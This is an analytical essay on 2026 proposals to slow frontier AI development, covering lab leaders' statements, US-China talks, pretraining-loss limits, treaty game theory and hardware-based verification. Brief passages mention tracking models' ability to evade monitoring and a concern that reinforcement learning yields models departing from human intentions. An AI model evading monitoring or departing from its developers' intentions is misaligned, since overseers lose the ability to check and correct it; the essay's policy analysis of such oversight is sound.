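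They had endorsed a slowdown and not a moratorium. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his plan. Frontier labs would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. With the help of democratic governments, the labs would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, which Amodei ranked by difficulty:

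- a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, which he thought the most feasible
- tests of every model before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that can develop better versions of itself

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War limits on the number of missiles. A country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little, because its rival could still retaliate. But if AI speeds up its own development, a small secret lead could keep growing, which makes *T* larger and the agreement harder to keep.

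The four leaders' statements also face the commitment problem, since public alarm may fade or a rival may release a better model.

### Who would write the limits

Many critics suspected that the labs wanted to write their own rules. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf added in his newsletter (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its work on safety.

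Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf's more important objection is that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank. An evaluator who works inside a lab by invitation can report a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

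The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown protects whoever is ahead, as the 1963 treaty did. The Chinese government, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a fraud, and both China and France refused to sign. But the treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and greatly reduced fallout. An agreement can therefore benefit those who are ahead and other people too. In the repeated game, members will leave an agreement that doesn't serve their interests.

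Self-interest is a larger problem for the terms of an agreement. Labs will probably prefer limits that leave them free where they are strongest, and evaluators whose reports they can edit. Their support for rules that work against their interests would be better evidence of sincerity than their essays. OpenAI provided some evidence of this kind in September, when it called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). Other technology leaders quoted there objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

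### What governments offered

Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to find ways to verify what models can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology clubs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting open-source models would make a later halt harder to enforce, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

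Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill the same day. It combines a prohibition, a moratorium and a licensing regime. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Firms would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

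The ban and the pause would apply in the United States, while the department worked with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Their argument fits the game, in which a rival who holds back alone gets the worst result. But how much a country loses by holding back alone depends on how far ahead it is. President Donald Trump said that week that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he was right, a short pause would have hurt the United States less than its opponents suggested.

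Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments created a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. They did not make clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Neither government accepted a limit on what its companies could build.

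An incident channel can still matter. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban treaty. The hotline did not limit weapons either, and nobody can show that it made the treaty more likely, but the two governments evidently found it easier to agree on communication first.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

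On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but not a halt to AI development or a limit on its speed. Disclosure and independent checks could make such limits easier to verify later, if the United States and China took part.

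The summit may have produced no limits because verification is weak, or because the American government did not want any. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who believes this and expects to win will prefer racing to mutual restraint. Kratsios objected to pausing at all and did not mention inspections. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. China's position is less clear. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but this does not necessarily mean he intends to slow down.

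### Choosing what to measure

The labs' discussion became more technical in November. A limit needs a quantity that every party can measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then train it with rewards on tasks such as writing code (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining.

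Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and commit not to go beyond them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior to an agreed standard. They would then set the next limits. He published OpenAI's figures as a start, although he recognized that they would help competitors gauge the company's progress.

Faster progress has also made quick detection more important. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, a developer who cheated unnoticed for three months could gain as much as it would have gained in 21 months at the earlier rate.

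Loss is a difficult basis for an agreement because companies divide text into different units, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic uses more units per word, so its models have a lower loss per unit and would seem closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could probably solve this by testing every company's models on a shared dataset.

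Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter "z". Its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would easily catch this, but a company could find subtler tricks, and some honest changes in training might look like tricks. They would therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and a reasonable third party to settle disputes, which Pachocki had not provided for.

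Under a limit on loss, researchers could also keep discovering better methods without using them in large models, then catch up very quickly if the agreement ended. The Soviet Union's burst of more than fifty tests in 1961 shows how fast a country can make up for a pause when its laboratories have kept working. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time, and they would add limits on research into better training methods.

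On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

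Kaplan also thought that a company could easily worsen its measured loss without weakening its model. His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The superpowers similarly moved their nuclear tests underground after the 1963 treaty banned them everywhere else. But underground tests released much less fallout, whereas Kaplan expects reinforcement learning to be more dangerous than the pretraining it would replace.

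He proposed that labs also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of the danger but are harder to define. The two companies had begun to share data that labs normally keep secret, but twelve weeks after the September statements they were still discussing what a limit should measure.

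### The case that a treaty would fail

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people's choices can change the size of AI's risks. Dasdan argues nearly the opposite, that developers and governments may be unable to choose restraint even when it would make all of them better off.

In his account, a developer who speeds up may capture the whole market if others hold back, and one who holds back may fall behind for good if others speed up. Each developer therefore does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, although a race leaves everyone exposed to a catastrophe. An agreement could in principle solve this, but there is no world authority to enforce it, developers can hide training runs and copy software, and it may be unclear which abilities are dangerous until someone has built them.

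Dasdan also compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on most of them. He gives the most weight to how hard it is to separate military from civilian uses. Nuclear weapons are valuable mainly for deterrence, and inspectors can track nuclear material between facilities. But armies and ordinary businesses use the same AI models and chips, so a country that gave up advanced military AI would also have to give up economic growth. Timing is another difference. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and other earlier treaties also followed the use of the weapons they covered, whereas a treaty on the most dangerous AI would have to come before anyone deployed it.

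These ratings are Dasdan's own judgments, and he does not measure how much governments value the future or how likely they are to detect cheating. In the current version of his paper, he calls coordination structurally difficult but not impossible, and he leaves open whether speeding up is the better choice in both cases. He cites a RAND model in which this is true for only part of the range of possible payoffs. In the rest of that range, neither side gains by racing if the other holds back, and they mainly need to trust each other. His argument therefore better supports doubt about a treaty under present conditions than a forecast that any treaty must fail.

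He names results that would count against his argument. One is a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months that includes the major developers. Another is a global limit on computing power or capabilities that governments enforce without anyone cheating. The September statements meet neither condition. But the nuclear moratorium lasted almost three years between bitter rivals with no treaty or inspectors, so a voluntary halt need not collapse at once. One advantage was that most nuclear tests were impossible to hide.

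### What verification could change

If detection limits which agreements can hold, better detection should make more of them possible. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are easier to observe than software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of using computer hardware to monitor or enforce such an agreement. The table lists five of them.

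| Method | What it could show | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customers use many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses computers that developers own themselves |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | 95% accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs some engineering; a customer can divide the work among several companies |
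| Monitoring of electricity use | Where large computing centers are | Usable now, but cannot tell AI training from work such as climate simulation |
| Meters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | No working prototype |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. By one estimate he cites, meters built into chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, which would make it easier for governments to have the meters installed, but those companies may not dominate production for that long.

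Counting the operations used to train a model may also become less useful. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would have allowed them. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on a lab's total computing power might work better than a limit on each model.

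Human inspectors could start sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations. The evaluators would report incidents, verify safety practices and monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. An inspector inside a lab could notice a forbidden training run well before it produced a finished model.

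In an early trial, the independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material.

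This may be enough for an agreement between labs. In Dasdan's version of the game, each side needs only a signal of alarm or no alarm, which an evaluator could give without revealing secrets. But the signal would have to be reliable, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Dasdan's proof assumes there are no false alarms. If punishments last forever, a single false alarm would end the agreement, so the labs would need a milder response to a first warning, such as a closer inspection.

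China would have little reason to trust an American evaluator chosen by an American company. An agreement between the two governments would probably need inspectors or instruments that both accept. The Geneva scientists tried to design such a system in 1958. They began four months before the moratorium and five years before the treaty, and their governments never built the network they proposed. The dialogue that Trump and Xi created could let experts from both countries work out what each can detect. The White House has described its subject only as the "risks and benefits" of the technology, which would allow that work but not require it.
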